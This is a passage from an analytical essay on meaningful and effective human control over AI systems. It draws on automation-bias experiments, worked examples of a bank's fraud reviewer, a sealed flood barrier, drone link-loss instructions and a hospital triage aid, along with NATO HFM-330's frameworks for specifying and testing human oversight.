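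Flemisch and colleagues are more doubtful about prior control. They give the example of a chaotic pendulum, which obeys known mechanical laws but soon becomes practically impossible to predict, because a tiny difference at certain points can lead to completely different motion. As the time between decision and effect grows and systems become more complex, they think most of the people involved would stop calling indirect control either effective or meaningful. Wood thinks distance in time or space never removes control by itself, though it calls for more precautions. But he assumes that armies act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. In practice, both views make control depend on whether the limits still fit the situation when the machine acts. That is easy to ensure for half a second around one vehicle, but a weapon that patrolled for a month would meet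 situations no commander had considered.

### Someone, somewhere in the system's life

The claim is much harder to refute if the person with efficacy can be anyone, acting at any stage, and Premise 3 is then true by definition. A designer might influence the system by choosing its sensors, a commander by restricting where it goes, and a regulator by withdrawing it. Withdrawing a product after an accident cannot prevent that accident, but it is a form of control over later ones. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) also allows for control before a system acts as well as in real time, and distinguishes both from oversight.

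A counterexample would have to be a system under meaningful human control that nobody has ever influenced. Suppose settlers in an abandoned valley find an automatic sluice gate that they can neither adjust nor remove. It releases water whenever the fields need it and holds it back whenever the village might flood. A hydrologist among them studies the gate until she understands it completely, and announces that she will take responsibility for it. If the gate later drowned someone, it would be absurd to blame her. The settlers do not control the gate, even though it does what they want.

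The tracing condition also excludes the hydrologist, since it requires a person involved in designing or using the system, and she has only watched it. By requiring involvement, the condition already requires some efficacy. This makes the weak version of the claim hard to deny but also less informative, because every AI system has designers who influenced it, including systems that are badly out of control.

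The claim that meaningful control requires effective control is informative only if it says who needs effective control, and over what. The person who answers for a system's conduct must have helped to determine that conduct while in a position to understand what they were doing. Suppose a car maker has a compliance officer who knows the car's limits and expects to take the blame for accidents, but whose objections the managers ignore. The managers then determine how the car behaves, while the officer is the one prepared to answer for it. Flemisch and colleagues cite Elish's term for this position, the "moral crumple zone", in which people are accountable for a machine that they cannot control.

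### Control gaps

A second argument for the same conclusion does not depend on blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that responsibility gaps do not exist. By their definition, a gap exists only if an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting and no human can be blamed for it. They argue that apparent gaps are either accidents, for which blame was never fitting, or cases in which someone is indirectly to blame, as a drunk driver is for his crash. Under a looser definition that counts any harm nobody can fairly answer for as a gap, accidents would still create gaps.

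Their replacement is the control gap, a mismatch between the causal control an artificial agent exercises and the moral control it should have or emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An automated car has a great deal of causal control, since it steers a heavy vehicle through crowded streets. It has a control gap if it can neither recognise a moral reason to stop nor behave as though it could. The gap exposes people to a risk they should not have to bear, so there is a duty to close it, whether or not anyone would be to blame for an accident. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two concepts, one about knowledge and one about misaligned control.

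Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways of closing a control gap: making the machine a moral agent, providing meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control. Regulation presumably counts as social control. Flemisch and colleagues recount, for example, that trading programs acting faster than anyone could follow helped cause a sudden stock market crash on 6 May 2010, and that new market rules followed.

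If the purpose of MHC is to close a control gap, then MHC requires a person who can affect the machine. A person who cannot affect it leaves the people nearby in as much danger as before, even if a court could find somebody to blame. But the same account implies that a system can be acceptably safe without MHC, since safety engineering might close the gap by itself.

### A flood barrier that nobody can correct

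The settlers' gate had no known designers, but people can also design a system carefully and then make it impossible for anyone to intervene. Suppose a coastal town builds an AI-run flood barrier and seals it to prevent sabotage, so that nobody can change the software, override the gates, switch the barrier off or remove it. The barrier closes before storm surges, opens for ships and stays open a little longer for a lifeboat. It does what people have reason to want, and would do so in any weather its builders anticipated.

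There is a good case that the barrier is under MHC. It responds to the relevant facts and reasons, and its builders understand it and accept that they must answer for it, so the tracking and tracing conditions both seem to be met. Guidance control does not require that the builders can still intervene. A fire-and-forget missile also cannot be corrected after launch, and Wood regards launching one as a normal exercise of control. The barrier may not leave a control gap either, since Veluwenkamp and Hindriks require only that a machine emulate moral control.

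The absence of a control gap is the weakest part of this case, because MHC is only one way of closing such a gap. A resident could regard the barrier as excellent safety engineering and still deny that anyone controls it. For Flemisch and colleagues, controlling a situation means having enough influence to keep it the way one prefers, so a passenger does not control a bus just because it is going where they want to go.

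Whether the barrier meets the tracking condition depends on which reasons are relevant. Suppose that after ten years the town votes to restore the salt marsh behind the barrier, and the marsh needs regular flooding. If the relevant reasons are the ones the townspeople adopt, the barrier fails to track them. Strictly speaking, it has failed since it opened, because tracking concerns what a system would do if the reasons were different. The builders could have connected the barrier to the council's records so that it would follow such votes, but then the council could correct it by voting, and it would no longer be an example of a system that nobody can correct.

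The relevant reasons might instead be the ones that ought to count, whatever anyone thinks of them. A sufficiently advanced barrier could then track those reasons perfectly even if no vote in the town affected it. Few people would call this human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can agree that it isn't, because they claim only that tracking and tracing are necessary for MHC.

Wood makes the opposite objection to the tracking condition, arguing that MHC does not require it at all. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F. A colleague who becomes ill in the cold is coming to visit, which is a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat does not respond to that reason. Wood concludes that the thermostat is still under MHC and that its owner has simply been forgetful. He adds that no rule of international law requires a weapon to track reasons.

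The thermostat is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to the whole mechanism through which a person acts, which here includes the owner. He could have remembered his colleague and changed the setting, so the owner and thermostat together can respond to the reason. A simple machine can therefore meet the condition because somebody can adjust it. Nobody can adjust the sealed barrier, so to meet the condition it has to respond to every relevant reason by itself.

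Wood could reply that controlling a tool is different from controlling the results of using it. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has MHC over the gun and exercises it criminally, even though they do not control where the bullets land. But then the minimal control that Article 36 objected to would count as MHC. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Wood's own requirement that people know how to use a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do.

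Time makes the biggest difference between the barrier and the missile. When the barrier opens, its builders can answer for it. Sixty years later they may all be dead, and nobody else may be able to understand the sealed software. The tracing condition would then fail, though the barrier had not changed. The town's needs may also change. If there is a 2% chance each year that the town develops a need the barrier cannot meet, the chance that this happens at least once in 30 years is

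1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45.

At the same rate, the chance that it happens during a missile's one-minute flight is negligible. Being unable to correct a system therefore matters little if the system runs briefly within well-chosen limits, but a great deal if it runs for decades.

Whether we should say that the barrier is under MHC also depends on what the control is for, which is the subject of a 2023 article by Jovana Davidovic. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention three purposes: avoiding unreasonable risks, preventing human responsibility from disappearing, and having "a place to turn to" when something goes wrong. The barrier achieves the first as long as it works well, and the second as long as its builders can answer for it. It does worse on the third, because a resident who wants the marsh back can ask the builders for an explanation or for money, but nobody can open the gates for her. *Four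 Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* describes systems under MHC as aligned with the relevant human reasons and capacities, and a sealed barrier makes no use of people's capacity to correct it.

The barrier is therefore under MHC for a while at most, until its limits no longer suit the town or nobody is left to answer for it. Any MHC over it depends on the efficacy of its builders. But the example does not show that somebody must always be able to switch a system off. The main reason to keep that ability is that builders never know whether they have thought of everything. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that people have a duty to keep the risks from artificial agents within morally acceptable limits, and anyone who seals a system gives up one way to fulfil that duty later.

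### Attack dogs and police dogs

Effective control can also exist without being meaningful. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a drug dealer who effectively controls his attack dog. If the dog attacks and stops on command, the dealer has efficacy. By his measure of success, he and the dog probably also do better together than either would alone, so they satisfy the performance reading too. Flemisch and colleagues contrast this with a well-selected and well-trained police dog, which is effective and under its officer's meaningful control.

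The police officer and the dealer might give their dogs exactly the same commands. For Flemisch and colleagues, MHC requires that the control also have a positive meaning for the people it involves, from the individual handler to society as a whole. The dealer's control has no such meaning for the people he threatens. The police officer uses the dog for purposes the public has approved, under rules that also protect the suspect.

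The Delft conditions do not separate the two dogs as clearly. The attack dog responds to the dealer's reasons, and the dealer understands the dog and knows that a court could punish him for what it does. If the relevant reasons are the deployer's, the dog is under MHC, like the weapon of the commander who deliberately breaks the law of war. Flemisch and colleagues recognise this problem and treat MHC as relative, so that a system can be under MHC with respect to some people while behaving in a way others find unacceptable. The attack dog is therefore a counterexample only if the relevant reasons are those of the dealer's victims or of society.

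A different example avoids this complication. Suppose that contractors adjust a welfare agency's fraud-detection program every day and steadily make it more accurate. They see only anonymous scores, and the agency hides from them that a high score stops a family's payments. The managers know what the scores do but have no way to understand the program. The contractors have EHC on both readings. But no one is in a position both to understand the program and to know what they might have to answer for, so the tracing condition fails regardless of whose reasons count.

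Dogs also help to show that the less people can settle in advance, the more MHC depends on an operator who can intervene at the time. Suppose a police dog does not let go when its officer calls it off. The officer has the training, the authority and a legal duty to stop using force once the suspect surrenders. But because her command has no effect, the dog's behaviour does not respond to the surrender, and MHC fails. The active protection system needs no such command, because the commander can foresee nearly everything it might do in half a second. Nobody can foresee a chase that well. Flemisch and colleagues observe that people have always tried to train animals to behave predictably, knowing that this works only up to a point.

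### Three ways to relate the two terms

Boardman and Butcher treated MHC and EHC as parallel components of appropriate human control. This explains the cases of the bail judge, who has MHC without improving the results, and the drug dealer, who has effective control that is not meaningful. It also explains how an army can have good reason to keep a person involved after tests have shown that the person does not improve accuracy. But it does not explain why the two kinds of control so often fail together. Disconnecting a stop button can damage both because both depend on the ability to affect the system, so they are not entirely separate.

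Liu and Xu's view, that EHC is how people put MHC into practice, explains the stop button better. A principle of human control has no effect until someone builds working controls, and an engineer asked to provide MHC will have to design displays, alerts and overrides. Their view explains the judge less well. They base the need for EHC on the claim that people and machines do better together than apart, which the experiments on human-AI combinations do not support as a general rule. Even where that claim is true, better results do not establish who is responsible for them.

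Liu and Xu also write that "meaningful" stresses the effectiveness of control, and by effective control they mean control that makes it possible to hold people responsible. By that definition, meaningful human control (MHC) trivially requires effective control. If effective human control (EHC) is a means to MHC, it is necessary only if there is no other way to achieve MHC. The commander of the armoured vehicle achieves MHC through limits set in advance, without an operator who can intervene, so MHC requires EHC only in the broadest sense.

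Flemisch and colleagues propose the phrase "MHC over effective systems". Boardman, a co-author, separated the terms with Butcher in 2019 and so has supported two different ways of relating them. In this phrase, "effective" describes the system, not the person's control over it. Unlike the other two views, this one includes the point that a system has to be reasonably good at its task before it can respond to anyone's reasons. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians away from crosswalks, so an instruction to brake for pedestrians could not have worked reliably there.

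A system can be under meaningful human control (MHC) without being effective. For example, a police dog that is too timid to chase anyone may still obey every command. Flemisch and colleagues sometimes call effectiveness a prerequisite of control, but they also present it as an aim to pursue alongside MHC, describing the two as sides of one coin. They suggest that MHC is a cluster concept, defined by several factors that have to be in balance. If that means no single factor is indispensable, their account cannot support the rule that MHC requires effective human control. Their account also leaves open what the person contributes, since a system can be very effective while its supervisor does nothing useful.

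The examples fit better if effective human control is divided into two parts. Meaningful human control requires only the first, which is that the decisions of the person accountable for a system, whether designer, commander or operator, take effect. The second is better performance, a separate aim that a legislature can choose to sacrifice by reserving bail decisions to judges. A contract that requires "effective human control" without defining it therefore leaves unclear whether the supplier must show that people's decisions take effect or that they improve the results.

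## How pursuing one can weaken the other

Boardman and Butcher warned that pursuing meaningful human control at the expense of effective human control, or the reverse, can do harm. In both cases, much of the harm arises because a person can carefully consider only so many decisions in a day.

### How approval becomes a habit

Suppose a bank's program flags accounts to freeze for suspected fraud. A reviewer has to approve each freeze, because a wrong one may leave an innocent customer unable to pay the rent. In an eight-hour shift with no breaks, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each account if the program flags 400, and 7.2 seconds if it flags 4,000.

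Suppose a proper check takes a minute, because she has to read the recent payments and look for an innocent explanation. She can check 400 proposals in 6 hours and 40 minutes, but 4,000 would take her almost 67 hours. She could check 480 properly and approve the other 3,520 unseen, or glance at all of them. If a glance takes five seconds, she has time to check 160 of the 4,000 properly, or 4%, and glance at the rest.

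The bank can go from sending her 400 proposals to sending her 4,000 without anyone deciding to end her control. The program is usually right, so most of her checks find nothing and look like wasted time. Managers send her more proposals and remove the confirmation screens that used to make her pause. She then misses more errors, so she overrules the program less often. A manager who watches the override rate may think the program has improved and see that as a reason to send her even more proposals.

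Suppose the program is wrong in 2% of cases. The reviewer catches half of its errors when she has 72 seconds and a tenth of them when she has 7.2 seconds. She never rejects a correct proposal.

| Proposals per shift | Program's errors | Errors she catches | Errors she approves | Accuracy with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 99.0% |
| 4,000 | 80 | 8 | 72 | 98.2% |

The bank handles ten times as many cases per reviewer and loses 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, which it could reasonably call a success. The reviewer is still slightly more accurate than the program alone, at 98%, so a little effective human control remains. Much less meaningful human control remains. Each day she approves decisions that wrongly cut off 72 customers from their money, and she could not tell most of them why. European data-protection authorities would probably regard most of these decisions as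 solely automated.

If rejecting a proposal takes longer than approving it, she also has a reason to approve when in doubt. If a rejection takes 40 seconds to type, she loses the time for more than five other proposals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions that carried an AI label. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected them less often. Because of this kind of automation bias, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write of "the downside of human-in-the-loop" in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

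### Experiments on following a machine's advice

In the largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

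Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

But the rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not measure error. The participants were also poor at the task. In five practice rounds without a time limit, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to follow a source they believe to be well tested. Whether the changes corrected mistakes is more informative about EHC. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that did so rose from about half to nearly 70% as their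 background in AI increased.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) separately counts harmful changes, in which people gave up their own answer for the AI's wrong one. The rate was no higher than 9.0% either at the US Military Academy at West Point or among the general public. The experiment does not cover errors of omission, in which people overlook something the machine has not flagged, as the Tempe operator did.

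*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong advice far more often. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

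| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, and the survey suggests that many other participants had no incentive to check. The radiologists are an exception to that pattern, though presumably no patient's treatment depended on their ratings. The bank's reviewer has a reason to check but lacks the time.

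Professionals may also defer to a machine while feeling in control of it, as van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues found in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021). Seven health professionals took the role of a doctor in a simulated pandemic and had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, to a ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited.

In one version of the task, a program gave advice and professionals made the decisions. Many changed their decision when the advice differed from their own opinion. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice reflected the choices of ten non-experts. The professionals had little time to find this out, and several said time pressure kept them from reading the program's explanations. Even so, they generally reported adequate control.

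Seven interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a thesis with a similar triage task, also found that participants did not resist the advice of a biased program that gave no explanations. A bank would therefore learn little about its reviewer's actual control by asking whether she felt in control.

### When compulsory approval makes results worse

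The bank might respond by forbidding any freeze without a proper check. The cost is delay, even at 400 proposals a shift, because proposals sometimes arrive in bunches and have to wait. In the standard queueing model, where arrivals and checking times vary at random, the average wait before a check begins is

wait = s × u / (1 − u),

where s is the average length of a check and u is the share of the reviewer's time that the checks take up. With one-minute checks, u = 60/72 ≈ 0.83 and the average wait is five minutes. Suppose a new rule requires a short written reason, which adds six seconds to each check. Then u rises to 0.92 and the wait to about 12 minutes. The checks are only 10% longer, but the delay has more than doubled, and a thief may use it to empty the account. At 4,000 proposals a shift, the queue would simply keep growing.

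A right to overrule the machine can also create work. In a second version of the triage task, the program handled some of the patients, and the professional could take over any of them. All the professionals liked this, but most felt they had to keep watching the program's patients as well as their own, because every bed it filled was one they could no longer use. Several found this too much to do properly.

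Rules meant to prove that oversight is genuine can encourage wrong overrides. Regulators have good reason to distrust a reviewer who approves everything, so a bank might require its reviewer to reject at least 5% of an AI program's proposals. If 2% of the proposals are wrong, she has to reject 50 out of every 1,000 when only 20 are wrong. Even if she finds all 20, she also rejects 30 correct proposals, and accuracy falls from the program's 98% to 97%.

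A reviewer may spoil good results even without a quota. The inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating for about 20% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions (r), but the wrong rating for about 20% of those with right suggestions (w). They would therefore improve a program's accuracy only if it was wrong more than half the time, according to the formula for an overseer's break-even point, w/(r + w). For the very experienced radiologists, the threshold is about 28%. These thresholds depend on one experiment with invented suggestions, but a hospital would be unlikely to buy a real program that was wrong so often.

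More time does not necessarily help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors, some using a language model, spent about nine minutes on each written case. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Leaving the final answer to the doctors therefore lost most of the improvement the model could have brought, at least on written cases prepared by someone else. The model is now several generations old, and both doctors and models may do better today.

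However, human involvement does not always lower performance. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) gave the pandemic task to 21 people without medical training. Each participant did the task alone first, then with three different programs in random order. One program gave advice, one shared the patients with the participant, and one made every decision based on instructions the participant had given beforehand. A medical expert had determined which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines.

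Only 54% of decisions complied overall, largely because there were too few beds. Compliance was highest when people and the program shared the patients. It was higher when the program advised people than when it decided alone. The program alone did not do significantly better than unaided people. More simulated patients survived in the two versions where people still took part in the decisions. In this task, therefore, reducing human involvement for efficiency would have damaged both kinds of control.

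The program followed simple rules, so a better one might have reversed the result. This fits the meta-analysis of human-AI combinations, in which people added most when they were better at the task than the AI. Participants did the unaided version first, so practice may also have helped them in the later ones.

People's sense of control did not differ significantly between the four versions, although in one they could not intervene at all. By contrast, *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, which used a firefighting simulation with 72 participants, found more meaningful human control and more moral trust in the machine when it was less autonomous.

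### The moral crumple zone

If the bank raises the volume without changing the approval rule, the reviewer loses most of her control but remains formally responsible. This puts her in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where the nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The name comes from the crumple zones of cars, which absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

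Suppose a customer loses her home because of a mistaken freeze. An investigator can spend an hour on evidence that the reviewer had seven seconds to assess. All of it was on the reviewer's screen, and the record shows that the reviewer approved the freeze, so the mistake looks like carelessness. Hawley objected to similar hindsight in the F-18 case.

The arrangement fails as MHC because the reviewer cannot fairly be held responsible for the decision. She had authority over the freeze but too little time to use it, which breaks the Delft group's rule on ability, authority and responsibility. Responsibility fairly belongs to the managers who set the number of cases. But the bank can always name someone as responsible, which can make it seem that there is no responsibility gap, and the more attention the reviewer's mistake gets, the less anyone asks about the managers.

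It fails as EHC because she catches only a tenth of the errors, and blaming her does not raise that share. If the bank dismisses her and gives her successor the same 4,000 proposals a shift, the successor will probably do no better. A frightened successor may even do worse, rejecting every proposal that looks doubtful or approving everything and keeping no notes.

Whether an operator who takes the blame is in a moral crumple zone depends partly on whether a careful, well-trained person in the same position would probably have prevented the harm. Nobody could properly check 4,000 proposals in one shift. The Tempe operator is a less clear case, because she could have watched the road.

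### Deciding before the clock starts

Supporters of prior control can reply that the conflict arises only because the bank wants human judgement at the worst moment. Its managers could instead spend a month deciding which accounts the program may freeze by itself, for how long, and how much money customers can still withdraw. The program would then act at once within those limits. Nobody would approve proposals by habit, no queue would form, and the managers could answer for the limits they had set.

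This is a good solution where people can foresee most of what may happen. A drone that loses its signal shows where it stops working. Suppose an army sends an armed drone to find a rocket launcher in a defined area, and an operator has to approve any strike. The enemy then jams the link. As Van den Bosch and colleagues point out, people can keep some MHC without a connection if they define in advance when the machine may act and how. The mission's planner might choose one of three instructions:

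| If the link fails | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | No strike happens without approval | Anyone with a jammer can end the mission |
| Circle and wait | No strike happens without approval, and the mission may resume | The drone uses up fuel, and the launcher may fire |
| Strike if the target matches a stored profile | The mission can succeed | Nobody can call off the strike |

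If the army always chooses return or waiting, it protects meaningful human control and accepts that many missions will fail. If it chooses the strike, it protects the mission and gives up the operator's approval. Under prior control, planners therefore face the same conflict before the mission begins.

The move is still worthwhile because the planner has hours instead of seconds, and can ask a lawyer, study test results and restrict the area, the type of target and the duration.

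But the planner cannot know what happens after the link fails. The launcher's crew may surrender, or a family may take shelter beside it. With a working link, the operator could have called off the strike. The planner can reduce this risk by letting the permission to strike expire. Suppose the chance that something relevant changes is 1% per minute, and the planner will accept a risk of at most 5%. The permission can then last t minutes, where

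0.99ᵗ ≥ 0.95, so t ≤ ln 0.95 / ln 0.99 ≈ 5.1.

After five minutes, the drone would have to return. A stricter limit would reduce the risk of an outdated strike but make the mission more likely to fail. The 1% estimate may also be too low during jamming, because jamming is a sign that the enemy is doing something.

Instructions can also have consequences their author did not intend. In the triage study by van der Waa and colleagues, the program that decided alone gave each patient a score of 3, 2 or 1 for severe, average or mild symptoms. It then added or subtracted 0.25 for each of up to four personal characteristics the professional had said should matter. Patients who scored 2.5 or more qualified for intensive care.

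Suppose a professional gave priority to people under 60 and to people with children, but not on grounds of gender or profession. A 40-year-old parent with average symptoms and a severely ill 70-year-old without children would then both score 2.5. If only one bed remained, the program would give it to whichever came first. Someone who answered the questionnaire that way probably didn't want this result.

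People who were present could adapt. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe participants who sent a severely ill but fit patient to a ward, against the guidelines, because they expected worse cases to need the intensive care bed. As a result, they followed the guidelines better across the whole group of patients. The program could not look ahead like this because nobody had programmed it to. A more capable AI system might manage with broader instructions, but the planner would then have to predict how it would interpret them.

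People also do not always feel responsible for what they have arranged in advance. The seven professionals were all uncomfortable when the program decided alone, and they did not feel responsible for its decisions, even though it applied values they had supplied. One who tried to supervise it complained, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". People can be responsible without feeling responsible, but those who do not expect to answer for their instructions may write them less carefully.

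Care matters more with prior control because mistakes repeat. If the bank's reviewer has a lapse of attention, one customer suffers, but a mistake in the managers' limits affects every customer of the same kind until somebody notices. A planner can also fall into the reviewer's habit by accepting yesterday's default limits every morning without asking whether they still suit the area. The planner then gives each flight no more thought than the reviewer gives a freeze in 7.2 seconds.

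## Specifying and testing a system for both

An organisation that wants both meaningful human control (MHC) and effective human control (EHC) has to turn them into tasks for particular people and requirements that a tester can check. Suppose a hospital wants a triage aid for its emergency department. The aid reads a new patient's vital signs, symptoms and medical record, and proposes either that a doctor should see the patient at once or that the patient can wait. A triage nurse accepts or changes the proposal. This example is invented, including all figures about the hospital and its aid.

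### Who does what, and when

HFM-330, the NATO research group that continued the exploratory team's work, divides a system's life into six stages: policy, design, testing, training, use and debrief. Boardman and McNeish describe what people do at each stage for military systems, and most of it also applies to a hospital.

At the policy stage, the hospital's board would decide whether a program may propose priorities and which laws and clinical guidelines apply. Policy shapes every later stage and changes over time, so a system that complied last year may not comply now.

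At the design stage, engineers and nurses would study how triage works and divide the tasks between the nurse and the program. Boardman and McNeish think this stage may affect people's involvement the most. They want designers to treat the loss of that involvement as a project risk and to keep reviewing the division of tasks with that risk in mind.

Testers would then assess both the nurse's part and the program's in every setting where the hospital plans to use the aid, including crowded winter nights, which may reveal more than quiet weekday mornings. Before the hospital starts using the aid, nurses learn what it can do and where it fails, and managers set limits for their own department, such as barring proposals for infants. During use, the nurses check proposals, and the managers can tighten the limits.

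At the debrief, staff and supplier ask whether people use the aid as intended and whether anyone has lost control of it. Boardman and McNeish consider debriefs especially important just after a system enters service, but want them to continue for as long as it is in use. Uber's recordings of its operators would have been useful in a debrief, but the company made little use of them before the Tempe crash.

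A list of stages does not show whether everyone who should have a task at each stage has one. Verdiesen and colleagues devised a framework for this in 2021, which crosses three layers of control with three periods. Boardman and McNeish call it perhaps the most comprehensive in the research literature. Their examples for military AI include:

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
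|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Laws, AI policies, legal review | Rules of engagement, legal advice to commanders | Evaluating policy, informing civil society |
| Socio-technical | Training, dividing tasks between people and machines | Operating procedures, recording who is responsible | Analysing incidents, reporting failures and misuse |
| Engineering | Requirements, testing, checking training data | Limits for the mission, monitoring for unexpected behaviour | Retraining the system on collected data |

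The governance layer covers the people who make the rules, the socio-technical layer covers the organisation that uses the system, and the engineering layer covers those who build and maintain it. The hospital could check each cell of the table and might find that it has trained its nurses and written procedures but that nobody analyses incidents. Even a full table would not show that people do these tasks well. The US Army, for example, could have entered "training" for its Patriot crews even though that training was poor.

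### The bow-tie model

Flemisch and colleagues, several of whom belonged to HFM-330, developed a model that connects the nurse's minute with a patient to decisions other people made years earlier. They took its shape from the bow-tie diagram used in safety engineering. Engineers in the chemical industry put a hazardous event at the knot, everything that leads up to it on the left, and everything that limits the damage on the right. Flemisch and colleagues put a critical situation at the knot, and use the diagram to design systems as well as to explain accidents.

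They focus on critical situations because a small change at certain moments can completely change what happens next. With the triage aid, this might happen when a woman arrives with early sepsis, which can look like flu, and the aid proposes that she wait. If the nurse changes the proposal, the woman sees a doctor at once, but otherwise she may be in intensive care by the morning.

The model places the person and the machine inside larger layers: groups of connected systems, organisations, societies and the planet. In the sepsis case, an analyst could enter the supplier's training data, the hospital's staffing budget and a government target for waiting times to the left of the knot. A second check on everyone in the waiting room would go to the right, followed by the hospital's inquiry, a court case and perhaps a new law. Flemisch and colleagues give rules of engagement as a military example.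 States and armed forces write the rules, soldiers learn them or engineers build them into a machine, somebody acts on them, and a court may later judge the result.

The six dimensions of human control describe a user's relation to a system. The bow tie model adds the organisation that decides how many patients the nurse has to see, and the society that decides what triage is for. Flemisch and colleagues suggest that "meaningful" in MHC may refer to a meaning that people in an organisation share, and they extend this to society's legal and moral concerns. They cite Rahwan's argument for keeping "society in the loop" when an algorithm affects many people besides its users. The nurse can correct a proposal, but she should not decide for the whole town whether a patient's age should count. The model shows where such a decision belongs, but not how to balance the competing interests.

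A bow-tie diagram can in principle extend indefinitely, so Flemisch and colleagues end it at the scale beyond which analysts expect no substantial effects. For defence and finance they include the whole Earth, and they advise adding a box for space. For a triage aid, the national health service is probably far enough. Flemisch and colleagues also concede that nobody can yet quantify the critical turning points of systems of people and machines. The diagram can help designers find influences they had overlooked, but a hospital therefore cannot use it to determine whether its nurses have enough control.

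### The NATO group's final report

In *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (NATO Science and Technology Organization, December 2025), the HFM-330 group classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), by who exercises it (one person or several), and by whether it is direct or indirect. The nurse who changes a proposal has direct control in real time. The managers who exclude infants exercise control beforehand and share it with the engineers who implement the exclusion.

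The group also distinguishes three generations of AI. The first is planning, search and control algorithms, the second is deep learning, and the third is generative AI. It separately considers AI distributed over several systems. These differences affect what a test can establish. An engineer can often read a planning algorithm's rules and work out what it will do, but usually has to try a deep-learning system on many cases to learn how it behaves.

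The group's central finding is that MHC belongs to a complex system of people and technology, rather than being a simple attribute of a machine, and that securing it takes action at different phases of the system's life. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the group identified 17 potential methods, including design guidelines, metrics for situational awareness and training for organisations, and used the bow-tie model to show how they relate. It found no universal solution and hopes the methods will provide a basis for further research. A hospital could choose from these methods, but it would still have to show that the ones it chose work.

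Outside NATO, the difficulty has been that people trying to put MHC into practice extended it in seemingly different directions. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) proposes operational principles and a generic framework to reconcile these versions. Common principles could help a car maker and a hospital learn from each other, but the number of seconds needed for review would still depend on the task.

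### Requirements with blanks

HFM-330 came closest to a usable test when it drafted system requirements from the six dimensions. In engineering, a requirement is an unambiguous, testable statement that a product must meet before the customer accepts it. The drafts that Boardman and McNeish reproduce have this form, but their key terms are placeholders in square brackets. For example, a system must provide "[sufficient time]" and enough information for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the situation. Each project has to replace the placeholders with measurable criteria and devise tests for them. These tests will probably involve real users in live or simulated conditions.

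Some of the draft requirements are more specific than the dimensions behind them. The time requirement calls for enough time to understand the situation and the system's state, predict what the system will do, decide and act, so a designer who allows only for pressing a button has not met it. Another requires that the person have enough information to judge in advance what the situation will probably be while the system acts without supervision. A third requires that people be able to constrain the system's effects, for instance by time, place or permitted action.

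The requirements refer throughout to an "appropriately trained" person but don't put that phrase in brackets, so a supplier whose product fails could blame the customer's training. The hospital therefore has to specify the training before the trial and give it to everyone who takes part.

The drafts have the same gaps as the six dimensions, so the hospital also has to require that a person accept responsibility and that a human and the machine together perform better than the machine alone.

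### An acceptance test for the triage aid

The hospital first times experienced nurses to find out how long a proper review takes. They need about 45 seconds to assess the patient, 10 to check the aid's state, 10 to consider what will happen if they accept the proposal, 15 to decide and 10 to enter a change. The hospital therefore requires that nurses have the full 90 seconds for at least 95% of proposals.

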